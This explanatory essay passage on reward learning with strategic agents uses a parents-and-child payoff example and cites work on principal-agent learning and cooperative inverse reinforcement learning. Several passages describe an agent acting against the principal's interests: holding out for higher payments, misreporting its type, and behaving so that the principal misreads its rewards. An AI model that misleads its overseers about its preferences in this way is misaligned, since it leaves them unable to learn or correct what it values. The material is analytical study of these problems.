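This example shows how much patience this can take. Suppose the only way home leads through the library, and the parents want their child to spend one period there and then go home. They offer 3 per period at the library and 2 at home. For the child, following their plan is worth 4, staying at the library is worth 5, and going to the park is worth 3. If he ignored later offers, he would stay at the library. But suppose he knows that the parents will keep the same offer if he follows the plan today and will stop paying for good if he doesn't. Staying at the library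 would then gain him 1 today and lose him 1 on every later day. He follows the plan if q/(1 − q) is more than 1, that is, if q is above 0.5.

The parents now have the behaviour they wanted, but they haven't necessarily learned his rewards. If they assumed he was choosing what was best for him that day, they would conclude that he prefers home to the library by at least 1, when he actually prefers the library by 1. The patient-agent result is therefore about steering an agent, and it doesn't guarantee that the principal can identify the agent's reward function.

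It also doesn't cover whether payments stay low. A child who can get 4 a day by holding out will still come home in the end, which counts as success for parents who care only about having him home. But parents who value having him home at 3.5 a day lose 0.5 a day by paying him 4.

The other conditions can fail too. The agent won't like every change if the principal does something unwelcome. If the parents close the road to the park, the child's best option falls from 3 to 2, so he now wants them to give up and can encourage this by going to the library every day. The threat to stop must also be believable. Parents who still want him home after he refuses their last offer will be tempted to make another, and if he expects this, he has less reason to comply.

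An agent that cares enough about the future to comply eventually may also be willing to hold out for many rounds first. The simulations averaged about ten rounds, but their agents did not think ahead about offers, so those averages don't show how long a strategic agent would take.

### Later work on strategic behaviour

Munro (2020), in *Learning Personalized Policy with Strategic Agents*, considers a principal that uses data about each person to decide how to treat them, for example when it sets prices or offers credit. This gives people a reason to change their behaviour to get better treatment. Munro shows that standard methods for choosing a rule from past data don't give the best rule in this case. If a shop sends coupons to customers who leave goods in their online baskets, other customers may start doing the same, and the old data won't show how they behave once they know about the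 coupons. Munro proposes an experiment that runs over time and converges to the best rule.

A large group may be easier to learn from than one child. If thousands of customers face the same rule, a single customer can hardly change next month's offers and so has little reason to give up a good deal today to influence them. Customers may still try to qualify for better treatment under the current rule, and Munro's experiment has to account for this behaviour.

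In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the agent's private type varies randomly from round to round. If the types are independent across rounds, lying about one affects later offers less than lying about a fixed preference would. The agent could still try to mislead the principal about how common each type is.

*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly like T^(2/3) over T episodes for both players, so halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes. But the players are learning how the environment responds to actions, so the bound doesn't measure how quickly a principal could learn the agent's reward function.

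### An agent that wants to be understood

An agent may also depart from its usual behaviour to help a principal whose goal it shares. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore gains by teaching the robot, even if this earns less reward at first.

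Suppose the park will be closed from tomorrow, and the parents will take the child to either the library or home on each of the next four days. They want him to be happy but don't know which he prefers. If he goes to the park today, he gets a reward of 3, but they learn nothing about the other two places. If they then choose at random, he gets 1.5 a day on average, for an expected total of 9. If he goes to the library today instead, he gets only 2. But if his parents understand that he is showing them the better of the two remaining places, he also gets 2 on each of the next four days, for a total of 10.

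Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in an example game that the person's best response to the robot taught it more about the reward than an expert demonstration did, and led to a better result. They conclude that designers should expect people who are trying to communicate to depart from expert behaviour.

The principal has to recognise that the agent is teaching. Parents who applied the ordinary IRL constraints would take their child's walk to the library as proof that he likes the library at least as much as the park. They would still choose the library while the park was closed, but they might also choose it after the park reopened. If they had been paying him to go to the park, he might have gone to the library just to get a better offer.
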